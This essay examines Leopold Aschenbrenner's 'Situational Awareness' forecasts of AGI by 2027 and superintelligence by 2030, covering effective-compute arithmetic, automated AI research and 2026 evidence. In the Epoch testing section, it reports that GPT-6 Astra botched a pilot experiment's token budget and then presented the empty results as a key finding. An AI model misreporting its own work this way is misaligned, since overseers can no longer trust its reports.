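# "The Decade Ahead": Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of the path from AGI to superintelligence

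## What Aschenbrenner meant by "the decade ahead"

"The Decade Ahead" is the subtitle of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner's 165-page series of essays. It forecasts AI that can do the work of AI researchers and, soon afterwards, AI far more capable than any human. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputes the charge, saying he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

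The essays came out on 4 June 2024, according to Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), a sceptical response on the website Lawfare. Aschenbrenner says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. The main title refers to a grasp of how fast the technology was moving, which he thought a few hundred people had at the time, most of them in San Francisco and in the AI labs. He later started an investment fund with the same name.

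### The five parts

Part I, "From GPT-4 to AGI", starts from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and extends past trends to the end of 2027. Part II, "From AGI to Superintelligence", is about what happens once AI systems can do AI research. Part III, "The Challenges", contains four essays: on the money, chips and electricity this would take, on the labs' weak defences against Chinese espionage, on keeping control of AI smarter than people, and on the contest between the United States and China. In Part IV, "The Project", Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of AI development. Part V is a short closing statement in which he disagrees with both those who want to pause AI and those who dismiss its dangers.

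The technical forecast fills Parts I and II, which together run to 67 pages. Part III is the same length, so much of the series is an argument about policy, and that argument depends heavily on the dates. For instance, Aschenbrenner wants the labs to tighten their security at once because he expects them to find the key algorithms for AGI within 12 to 24 months, and to lose them to China just as quickly.

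### The vocabulary

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a tenfold increase, two are a hundredfold, and five are a 100,000-fold. A threefold increase is about half an OOM. OOMs are base-10 logarithms, so when increases multiply, their OOMs add. For example, training a model on ten times as many chips for ten times as long uses a hundred times the computation, which is an increase of 1 + 1 = 2 OOMs.

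Most of the OOMs he counts are OOMs of *effective compute*. "Compute" here is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with less of it, and he treats that saving as though the lab had bought more hardware:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a lab trains its next model with 100 times the computation of the last one (2 OOMs), using methods that need only a tenth as much for the same result (1 OOM), its effective compute grows a thousandfold (3 OOMs). With the old methods, the lab would have needed 1,000 times the computation of the last model to match the new one.

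*Unhobbling* is his word for changes that release abilities a trained model already has. His first illustration is a hard maths problem. A person who had to answer it instantly would usually get it wrong, and language models had much the same handicap until people began prompting them to reason step by step. Software built around the model can also help. He reports that GPT-4 solved about 2% of the real software-engineering tasks in SWE-Bench by itself, and 14–23% inside Devin, a coding agent. He calls unhobbling the hardest kind of progress to quantify, and he treats it as additional to his headline count of OOMs.

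Aschenbrenner defines *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) as an AI system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which had been his own job. Elsewhere he widens this to nearly every job that people can do remotely, and at one point he loosens it to models as smart as PhDs that work alongside people as colleagues. An AI colleague that still needed a human to check its plans would meet the loosest definition but not the strictest. His argument depends on the strictest, because only full automation of AI research would remove the human bottleneck from that research. Kannegieter describes AGI as AI that can automate complex knowledge work at or above human level, which is closer to the remote-work definition.

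Aschenbrenner gives the example of a "drop-in remote worker". A company gives the system an account on its messaging service, lets it read internal documents, assigns it a project and gets the finished work back weeks later. By this definition, AGI can arrive before robots and before widespread adoption. He allows that medicine and law might be slow to adopt such systems.

Aschenbrenner uses *superintelligence* to mean AI vastly more capable than humans across intellectual work. Part of the advantage he describes is quantity, with billions of copies each thinking many times faster than a person. He considers quality more important, and gives a small example from the board game Go. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo's 37th move was brilliant, and Aschenbrenner says no human would have played it. He expects superintelligence to do the equivalent in many fields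 at once, such as writing code that no engineer could follow even with decades of explanation.

### What "decade" refers to

Nowhere does he define the subtitle, and his use of the word shifts from passage to passage.

Aschenbrenner most often uses "the decade" to mean the calendar decade, the 2020s. When he writes in the introduction that machines will be smarter than "you or I" by the end of the decade, he means by about 2030. Part IV gives explicit dates. He expects the *intelligence explosion*, the rapid rise in ability that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI, to be under way by 2028/29, and superintelligence to follow by 2030. In the closing part he describes the whole series as the scenario he thinks most likely for "the rest of this decade". In this sense, "the decade ahead" covers only about six years from when he published.

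Sometimes, though, he means the next ten years, which would run from June 2024 to June 2034. In an addendum to Part I titled "It's this decade or bust", he switches between "this decade", "the coming decade" and "the next decade" within a page or two. He also says that if the present growth in computing does not produce AGI in the next 5 to 10 years, AGI might be a long way off.

Some readers attach the date 2034 to the series, but that year does not appear in the text of the introduction, the essays or the closing part. Aschenbrenner's blog post announcing the series described its subject as the strategic picture of AGI and gave no end date either. The date comes from Axios, which ended the headline of its 23 June 2024 article, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, with the words "AI from now to 2034". This is a natural reading of the subtitle, since 2034 is ten years after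 publication. But none of the article's ten takeaways gives a date later than 2030, and the one that mentions 2030 puts a question mark after it, as Aschenbrenner did in his table of the eras of economic growth.

Aschenbrenner's third use of "decade" is as an amount of research progress. He writes that automated researchers could compress "a decade of algorithmic progress" into a year. He puts the trend in algorithmic efficiency at about half an OOM a year, so ten years of it come to 5 OOMs, which he thinks AI systems could deliver in one year.

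Aschenbrenner twice calls the 2030s a story for another time, at the end of Part II and in the closing part. He does briefly predict that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, and that the world will be unrecognisable by the end of that decade. But he gives none of the year-by-year detail that he provides for the period up to 2030.

### The dated forecasts

| When | What he expected | How firmly he put it |
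|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | AI models outpace many college graduates | Flat prediction |
| By 2027 | AGI | "Strikingly plausible"; elsewhere, "on course" |
| 2027/28 | The Project, a US government AGI programme | Inevitable in some form; the timing less certain |
| By the end of the decade | Superintelligence | Flat prediction |
| The 2030s | A century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, and an industrial explosion | Expected, but "hard to predict" |

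The first row follows the website. The PDF of 6 June 2024 lacks the word "many", which makes its claim rather stronger.

Aschenbrenner thinks the Project is more likely to be something like a joint venture between the labs, the cloud-computing companies and the government than a nationalisation. The labs would agree to merge more or less voluntarily, and the defence department would deal with them roughly as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He presents this chiefly as a description of what governments do when a technology becomes decisive in war, though he also argues that it would be the least bad option.

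He imagines superintelligent systems working on every branch of research in the 2030s, with robots carrying out the physical part. Economic growth might then reach 30% a year or more, compared with about 2% now. He acknowledges that regulation and public resistance could hold some of this back.

Aschenbrenner also offers a slower version of the steps in the middle of the table, in which AI first does most of an AI researcher's job while people cover its blind spots. In this version, AI fully automates the job in 2027 or 2028, and the tenfold speed-up in research that leads to superintelligence follows in 2028 or 2029. Superintelligence still arrives by the end of the decade, so on his account AGI could come a year late without changing that forecast.

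Aschenbrenner gives no probabilities for his dates. He says the error bars are very large and that he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong. Yet he writes in the introduction that superintelligence *will* exist by the end of the decade, so readers have to guess how surprised he would be if his dates were wrong.

### If AGI does not come soon

The forecasts in the table depend on one another. Superintelligence by 2030 depends on having AI systems that can do AI research a year or more earlier, and the upheaval of the 2030s depends on superintelligence. The Project also depends on those systems, since Aschenbrenner expects Washington to act once leading scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close.

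He names several ways in which that first link could fail. The labs might run out of text to train on and find no substitute. Unhobbling might stop short, leaving expert chatbots where he had expected expert colleagues. Or the long trends in computing and algorithms might simply break. (He also mentions a surprise in the other direction, a breakthrough that brings AGI earlier than 2027.)

The growth in effective compute rests on one-time gains, above all a leap in spending that cannot go on for long, so Aschenbrenner thinks this growth must slow in the early 2030s. If the present burst is enough to reach AGI, he expects progress to speed up because AI systems will do the research. If it falls short, he expects a "long, slow slog" rather than a short delay with progress continuing at the same pace.

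This is why he makes a claim about the *modal* year for AGI, the single most likely one, and is less concerned with the *median*, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A forecaster might give AGI a 40% chance of arriving between 2025 and 2030 and spread the other 60% evenly over the next sixty years. Each year up to 2030 then gets nearly 7%, and each later year gets 1%. The most likely years all fall in this decade, but the median is 2040. Aschenbrenner could accept that forecast as reasonable. He and the forecaster would disagree about how hard AGI is to build but agree that the late 2020s are the most likely time for it.

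Aschenbrenner expects the 2030s to bring a century's worth of new technology if AGI has arrived by then, and slow growth in effective compute if it has not. In the second case, he concedes, language models might still matter as much as the internet did, but the last three rows of the table would no longer have a basis.

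## Counting orders of magnitude, and why the forecast centres on this decade

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast of AGI by 2027 on a count of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Part I of *Situational Awareness*, he estimates that effective compute will grow by about as many OOMs between GPT-4 and the end of 2027 as it did between GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and GPT-4. GPT-2 could barely put together a few coherent sentences, while GPT-4 did well on high-school exams. He expects another leap that large and thinks it could well lead to AGI.

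### The count

| OOMs of | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute (the sum) | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

The past compute figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. Aschenbrenner thinks a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, which would add 2 OOMs of compute, is "very likely" by the end of 2027. He calls a cluster costing $100 billion or more, which would add nearly 3, "plausible".

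His best evidence on algorithms comes from image recognition, where researchers published most of their methods. The computation needed for a given accuracy fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Four more years at that rate would add 2 OOMs, the middle of his range. He also points out that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash roughly matched the original GPT-4 at maths and cost 57 to 85 times less to use. But he admits that a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

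Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs in four years, a 100,000-fold increase, is higher than his own trend rates imply. Half an OOM a year from compute and another half from algorithms add up to 4 OOMs, a 10,000-fold increase. If algorithms contribute 2 OOMs, compute has to contribute the full 3 to reach the figure he repeatedly cites, and that depends on the cluster he called only plausible. On the trend rates alone, the second leap would be smaller than the first.

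A date in one of his footnotes could resolve this discrepancy, though he uses it for something else. OpenAI says it finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022, so the period to the end of 2027 is about five years. Five years at the trend rates does give 5 OOMs.

### What he left out of the sum

Aschenbrenner leaves unhobbling out of the total because he has no common scale for it. A technique could be worth a tenfold increase in effective compute in maths and nothing in translation, so it would have no single value in OOMs. He credits step-by-step reasoning with the equivalent of more than 10 times the effective compute on maths problems. Training on human feedback had a larger effect, but it was measured by people's ratings. They rated a small model with this training as highly as a model over 100 times larger without it.

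The omission could be large. In 2024, models could think usefully for only a few hundred tokens (word fragments), which he compares to a few minutes of a person's work. He asks what would happen if they could use millions, the equivalent of months. In the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play could replace 1 OOM of training. He estimates that if language models behaved the same way, 4 OOMs more thinking might be worth about 3 OOMs of training. That would equal more than half of his whole forecast.

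He concedes that the labs may be running out of data. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens. A widely used copy of much of the web holds over 100 trillion, but removing duplicates leaves about 30 trillion, and much of that is junk. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. Without a new method, he writes, progress would level off however much the labs spent, and he sees "a very real chance things stall out".

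He expected the labs to get past this, partly because people learn much more from a page than models do. A student reads a few pages of a maths textbook slowly, tries the problems, fails and tries again, whereas a model in training processes the book quickly and only once. AlphaGo started by imitating human games, then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. He thought language models needed some equivalent of this self-play.

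### "This decade or bust"

Aschenbrenner says he used to doubt that AGI would come soon, because it seemed unreasonable to single out his own decade. He changed his mind when he came to think that uncertainty about what it takes to build AGI should be spread over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute instead of over years. Effective compute grows at very uneven rates. Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, gave 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade at its best, while he expects about 5 in four years and more than 10 over the 2020s.

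Aschenbrenner gives three reasons this pace cannot last. By 2030 the largest clusters may cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, which he considers close to the most anyone could afford. After that, budgets could grow only as fast as the economy, about 2% a year, and a tenfold increase would take 116 years. Chips have improved unusually fast because designers have specialised them for AI, which they can do only once. And AI research has grown by hiring, which must slow when most of the available talent already works in the field.

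A made-up example illustrates the argument. Suppose AGI needs between 0 and 20 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, with every amount equally likely. Suppose also that effective compute grows by 1.25 OOMs a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2030 (Aschenbrenner's rate of 5 OOMs in four years, extended to 2030) and by 0.25 OOMs a year after that. By the end of 2030 it has grown by 10 OOMs, which is half the range, so the chance of AGI by then is 50%. The other 10 OOMs take another 40 years. The table also shows results for a narrower and a wider range.

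| OOMs AGI might need | Chance in each year to 2030 | Chance in each later year | AGI by the end of 2030 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 10.4% | 2.1% | 83% | Late 2027 |
| 0–20 | 6.25% | 1.25% | 50% | End of 2030 |
| 0–40 | 3.1% | 0.6% | 25% | End of 2070 |

The median differs by more than forty years between the top and bottom rows, but in every row the most likely years are those up to 2030. Aschenbrenner says readers' own most likely year should "certainly" fall around then too.

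"Certainly" is too strong. In the example, OOMs pass five times faster before 2031 than after. The most likely year will still be after 2030 for someone who thinks each OOM beyond the tenth is more than five times as likely to be the decisive one as each OOM before it. A person confident that AGI needs at least 15 more OOMs is one example. Others might reject OOMs as a unit because they think AGI requires a new idea that bigger computers will not bring any closer. Aschenbrenner's partial answer is that the money and talent now pouring into AI also go into the search for new ideas, and that this influx will slow at about the same time as the pace of OOMs.

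The odds also fall as OOMs pass without AGI. If growth has kept the example's pace, 5 OOMs will have passed by the end of 2026. For someone who thinks AGI has not yet arrived, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then 71% with the narrow range, 33% with the middle one and 14% with the wide one, all lower than at the start.

### Whether OOMs measure ability

Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school student and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He calls the comparison highly imperfect, but he needs something like it to describe what another jump of the same size would mean in ability as well as compute.

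Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but ten points on a test can be a small improvement or an enormous one. Test scores can rank two models without showing how far apart they are. Lewis compares two popular measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen in roughly a straight line. The "time horizon", which the evaluation group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), has grown exponentially. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Lewis thinks both graphs show the same progress with a different vertical axis. He points out that if ability really rose in proportion to the time horizon, the step from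 Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

Aschenbrenner's defence is that performance has improved with compute in a remarkably regular way. He cites a consistent trend over 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and steady improvement at coding problems over 6. This is good evidence that more effective compute will keep producing better scores, but it doesn't show what score would indicate that a system can do a researcher's job.

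*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, raises a related objection that Aschenbrenner narrows general intelligence to success at things like exams and software problems. This doesn't apply to his strict definition of AGI, which covers a whole job, but it does apply to most of his evidence about GPT-4. The count of orders of magnitude therefore supports a forecast of much better models by 2027, but we would have to watch those models work to know whether they are good enough to be AGI.

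### Whether algorithmic progress is separate from compute

Adding the two kinds of OOM assumes that a better algorithm multiplies efficiency by the same amount on a small computer as on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify which inventions were responsible.

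They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, an older type of network, but multiplying the separate gains had predicted a 21.7-fold gain. Small improvements partly overlap, so a forecaster who multiplies their gains will overestimate the total.

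The big gains appeared only at large scale. When the team trained the older networks and Transformers (the design behind today's language models) at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. They attribute 88% of it, counted in OOMs, to the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

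The extrapolation is long, since none of the models in these experiments had more than about 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and frontier models are thousands of times larger. It also stops before the reasoning models of 2024. But if it is roughly right, the steady algorithmic gain of half an OOM a year comes partly from the steady growth of computers. That would weaken the forecast for 2027 only slightly, because the labs are still building larger clusters. It would strengthen the "bust" half of the argument, since algorithmic progress would slow along with spending. It also makes Aschenbrenner's advice to trust the trendline seem riskier, because the trend has depended heavily on two inventions and might need a third to continue.

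### Whether growth must slow around 2030

Spending is still below Aschenbrenner's ceiling of a trillion dollars a year. The New Atlantis puts Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre programme that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, at about $100 billion a year. That is a tenth of his ceiling, and as a share of the American economy it is close to what the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost at their peaks. One more OOM of spending therefore looks conceivable. A second would cost $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of American output, and it is hard to see who would pay for that before AI had transformed the economy.

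A shortage of electricity might slow the growth in compute sooner. Aschenbrenner expected power to be a tighter limit than chips, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog post that checks his predictions against events up to May 2026, largely supports this. Waiting times for large gas turbines had reached six years, and manufacturers were sold out through 2027. If a lack of power holds back the clusters of 2028 and 2029, the fast period ends early and fewer OOMs fall within this decade.

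The slowdown could also be milder than he thinks. He calls algorithmic progress the hardest part to predict and expects no hard limit to it soon. If algorithms alone kept adding half an OOM a year after 2030, the second half of the 0–20 range would take 20 years instead of 40. The chance of AGI in each of those years would be 2.5%, still well below the 6.25% for each year up to 2030. The late 2020s would remain the most likely time, but the slowdown afterwards would be too mild to call a "bust".

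### The forecast in late 2026

The inputs seem to be roughly on his schedule. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, or about 0.6 OOMs. Five years of growth at that rate from 2022 would give 3 OOMs, the top of his range. But labs keep most details of their best models private, so outsiders cannot measure the total directly. The plans for data centres are on the scale he imagined. His rough projection for 2028 was a cluster drawing about 10 gigawatts, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists a planned Meta site of 7.5 gigawatts, with ten gas plants on order.

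Aschenbrenner's sum of orders of magnitude has become harder to check because more of the improvement now comes from reinforcement learning, which does not fit neatly into a count built on ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a trained model practises on problems and learns from its successes. This is close to the second stage he wanted for language models, and it is probably the main reason the data limit has not stopped progress.

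Aschenbrenner's forecast about thinking time came true quickly. In September 2024, three months after the essays, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It could produce up to 100,000 tokens, which The New Atlantis equates to two days of focused human work. He had left OpenAI five months before the release, so he may have been better informed than most, though he says he relied on public information. He was also right about GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. When he wrote, the best model scored about 60% and experts in the relevant field scored about 80%. He expected models to master the test within a generation or two, and by May 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 94.3%.

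Agents that operate a computer now exist too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor completed 65.7% and took nearly twice as long.

Aschenbrenner predicted that models would solve science problems that take PhDs days, but in mathematics AI has gone further and solved problems that experts had worked on for years. Ben Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 an OpenAI system proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, is well defined in four dimensions, and that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version. His *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026) reports that another system, running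 an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day of its run.

Some people think current models are already AGI, or close to it. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported on launch day that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more modest claim, calling the model the automated research intern he had wanted. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI. His definition covers most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer but, he notes, not most actual jobs.

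AI agents look less capable when tested on actual jobs. The Remote Labor Index compares their work with that of paid freelancers on real projects, from architecture to data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept it. This comes close to testing for Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and the Center for AI Safety, in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. That is a sixfold improvement, but the agent still fails on about five projects in six.

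Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which is closer to the job in Aschenbrenner's definition. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models met 65% of the standards for human staff, and that every piece of work would have needed revision or been discarded. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Agents did better on coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, than on work that called for judgement. They could suggest promising lines of research but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. They did master making basic charts, which Epoch dropped from the test because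 it has now partly automated that step.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November. Again, no model met the staff standard on any task, not even the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A system that can prove a theorem beyond most mathematicians and then mistake its own error for a discovery is hard to place on a scale from high-schooler to PhD. One likely reason for this unevenness is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Programs can check a proof or a piece of code, but none can check whether an experiment was worth running.

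Much of an AI researcher's work is of that second kind, and Aschenbrenner's strict definition of AGI covers all of it. To meet his date, a system would have to choose a promising question, design the experiment, notice when the set-up was broken and report the result correctly, without a person checking its work, by the end of 2027. That leaves just under thirteen months. Progress is fast enough that nobody should rule it out, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it has happened. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. A simpler test may be whether the labs still need people to catch mistakes like the one with the token budget. If they do in January 2028, he will have missed his date on the strict definition, even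 if the models have proved many theorems by then.

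## From AGI to superintelligence: ten years of algorithmic progress in one

The count of OOMs ends at AGI. To get from there to superintelligence by 2030, Aschenbrenner needs a second argument, which he makes in Part II of the series, *From AGI to Superintelligence*. He opens it with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion". Aschenbrenner asks for less than Good did. AI only has to take over one job, AI research:

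1. By about the end of 2027, AI systems can do everything an AI researcher does.
2. The labs have enough chips to run the equivalent of about 100 million such researchers.
3. With that much labour, research on algorithms goes ten times faster.
4. Algorithmic efficiency has been improving by about 0.5 OOMs a year. It now improves by 5 OOMs in about a year, as much as human researchers would have managed in ten.

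Five OOMs is roughly the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and this time the jump would start from systems as good as the best human researchers. Aschenbrenner thinks it could produce superintelligence less than a year after AGI.

Aschenbrenner considers AI research unusually easy to automate because, unlike biology, it doesn't need a physical laboratory. An AI researcher reads papers, thinks of a question, codes an experiment and interprets the result, all on a computer. He also points out that some of the big discoveries were simple. Residual connections, for instance, add a layer's input back to its output. This second point is weaker than it looks, because a simple idea may still have been hard to find.

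### A hundred million researchers

The figure of 100 million comes from a footnote. Aschenbrenner supposes that the labs will have tens of millions of GPUs (AI chips) by 2027, counted in units of Nvidia's A100, which costs about $1 an hour. GPT-4 Turbo cost about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, so a dollar bought 33,000. With 30 million chips:

30 million GPUs × $1 an hour × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour

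He assumes that people think at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour:

1 trillion ÷ 6,000 ≈ 170 million people

He rounds this to 200 million, then halves it to leave chips for experiments.

The estimate assumes that the best models will cost about as much per token in 2027 as in 2024, despite being far more capable. It also leaves no chips for paying customers. Aschenbrenner has since given a more realistic share of computing power for internal use, in a November 2026 letter to his fund's investors. According to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a Tencent News account of the letter, Anthropic spent about 15% of its computing power in September on its own use of Claude. Fifteen percent of 200 million is 30 million. If a model also needs ten tokens of reasoning for every one of a person's, that falls to 3 million. This would still be about 10,000 times the few hundred researchers at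 a leading lab, so Aschenbrenner is right that the exact number hardly matters.

Aschenbrenner expects the automated researchers to be fast as well as numerous. A lab can run fewer copies at higher speed, and he suggests a million of them working at 100 times human speed. The rule of thumb he cites gives a lower number, because replacing 125 copies with one that is 25 times faster loses four-fifths of the total output. He assumes the 100 million equivalents are really 20 million copies working at five times human speed, which the lab could exchange for about 160,000 working at 125 times human speed. He hopes they would soon make up the loss by finding ways to run themselves with less compute.

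Far more depends on the third step, where Aschenbrenner assumes that a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster. He thinks this is conservative, if anything. Each tenfold increase in effort would only need to speed up progress by less than 50%, which would be a cautious assumption if labour were the only input to research.

### Experiments need chips too

Researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training a model with it. The automated researchers would have no more chips for this than the people they replaced, so they might spend most of their time waiting for results. Aschenbrenner says this limit on chips is probably the most important bottleneck.

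He credits his friend James Bradbury with the most compelling version of the objection. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, compared with perhaps a thousand people on the relevant teams at the labs, yet the labs make most of the progress at the frontier. If research effort mattered so much, the academics should contribute more. Bradbury argues that they don't because they lack the compute.

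Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand of these academics are good enough to count, that until recently most of them were not working on language models, and that outsiders don't know the details of how labs train frontier models. The last point is his strongest, because automated researchers would have access to everything the lab knows. He also mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more experiment compute than OpenAI without pulling far ahead. If the rumour is true, it suggests that compute is not sufficient for fast progress, but it does not show that more thinking can replace compute.

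Aschenbrenner himself estimates that automated researchers could use each chip at least ten times as effectively. Colleagues at the labs told him that avoiding bugs and running only informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. An intern told him about a senior researcher who kept turning down experiments because he could already predict the results, and Aschenbrenner thinks an AI trained on millions of experiments would be even better at predicting them. Many experiments can also be small. The Transformer's inventors trained the original on eight GPUs in a few days. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a good idea can look much less valuable in small experiments than it is.

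The remaining question is how far labour can stand in for chips. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, a lab needs 4 times the labour to double its speed and 100 times the labour to go ten times faster. A million times the labour would make it a thousand times faster, so Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup is very cautious by comparison. But a real lab might have a maximum speed, which this formula leaves out. If testing each advance takes some minimum amount of computing, progress will level off however much labour the lab adds. The ceiling could be at 3 times the old speed or at 30, and the lab may not be able to tell which from modest increases in labour.

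### The parts of the job that resist automation

If AI does 70% of a researcher's work instantly and the rest takes people as long as before, the whole job gets done only 3.3 times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, AI has to do 90% of the work, and the last tasks may be the hardest.

Aschenbrenner agrees with the economists who make this point about whole economies, but his argument only requires automating one job, AI research. People could still be cutting hair during an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to have blind spots for a while, but thinks a better model or more unhobbling would remove them within a few years. By the time AI matched people at its weakest skill, it would be far better than them at coding.

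This is why his schedule is slower, with the speed-up growing from 1.5–2 times in 2026/27 to at least three times in 2027/28 and ten times in 2028/29. In late 2026, models clearly have the blind spots he predicted. Epoch AI's tests found models that code well but still struggle to turn a promising idea into a workable experiment. The schedule allows labs about a year to fix that.

### Ideas get harder to find

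Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further OOM of progress takes more effort than the last. One objection is that 100 million automated researchers would therefore only maintain the present rate of progress, which Aschenbrenner finds implausible. Labs have kept up the pace by expanding from tens of researchers to hundreds, and he guesses they would need thousands within four years. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if a million-fold increase were just enough to maintain that rate.

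Another version is that progress would surge and then fizzle out. He tests this by asking whether 100 times more algorithmic progress takes more or less than 100 times the research effort. Progress of half an OOM a year gives a hundredfold gain in four years. He estimates that research effort at a leading lab, adjusted for quality, grew perhaps tenfold over such a period. If algorithms become 100 times more efficient, the same chips can run 100 times as many automated researchers. The next hundredfold gain needs only 10 times as many, so it arrives sooner and progress accelerates.

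The calculation leaves out the growth in experiment compute, which also contributed to past progress. Suppose this compute grew a hundredfold while labour grew tenfold. Under Cotra's formula, combined effort then rose by a factor of √(10 × 100), or about 32. That is still less than 100, so progress would still accelerate, but the margin is much smaller. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality, but much of that saving disappears if researchers have to keep testing ideas on ever larger models.

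Aschenbrenner argues that even if the process cannot sustain itself, a million-fold increase in effort might produce several OOMs before it slows down. He compares this to a country that raises its science spending from 1% to 20% of GDP, where growth eventually returns to its old rate, but only after decades of faster progress. Algorithmic progress must have a limit, since 25 OOMs would mean training GPT-4 with about ten arithmetic operations, but he sees no reason to expect that limit within the next 5 OOMs.

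The evidence from 2026 mildly supports Aschenbrenner's forecast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR evaluators who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But labs have had only about a year of fast progress in which diminishing returns could appear.

### How much faster AI research has become

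Quoted speed-ups may measure different things. 晓静 lists several figures for activity from Aschenbrenner's letter. Anthropic's AI agents work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and each engineer delivers more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. OpenAI's research organisation now gets about 8 agent workdays for each human one, up from 0.7 in May 2025. But Aschenbrenner concedes that a researcher with 50 times the code may run only about twice as many experiments, because chips are scarce and some decisions still need a person.

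| What speeds up at Anthropic | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Code delivered per engineer | More than 45 times the 2024 level |
| Research labour | About 10 times (Cotra); about 12 times (staff's own reports) |
| Algorithmic progress | 2–3 times |
| Overall progress in capabilities | About 2 times |

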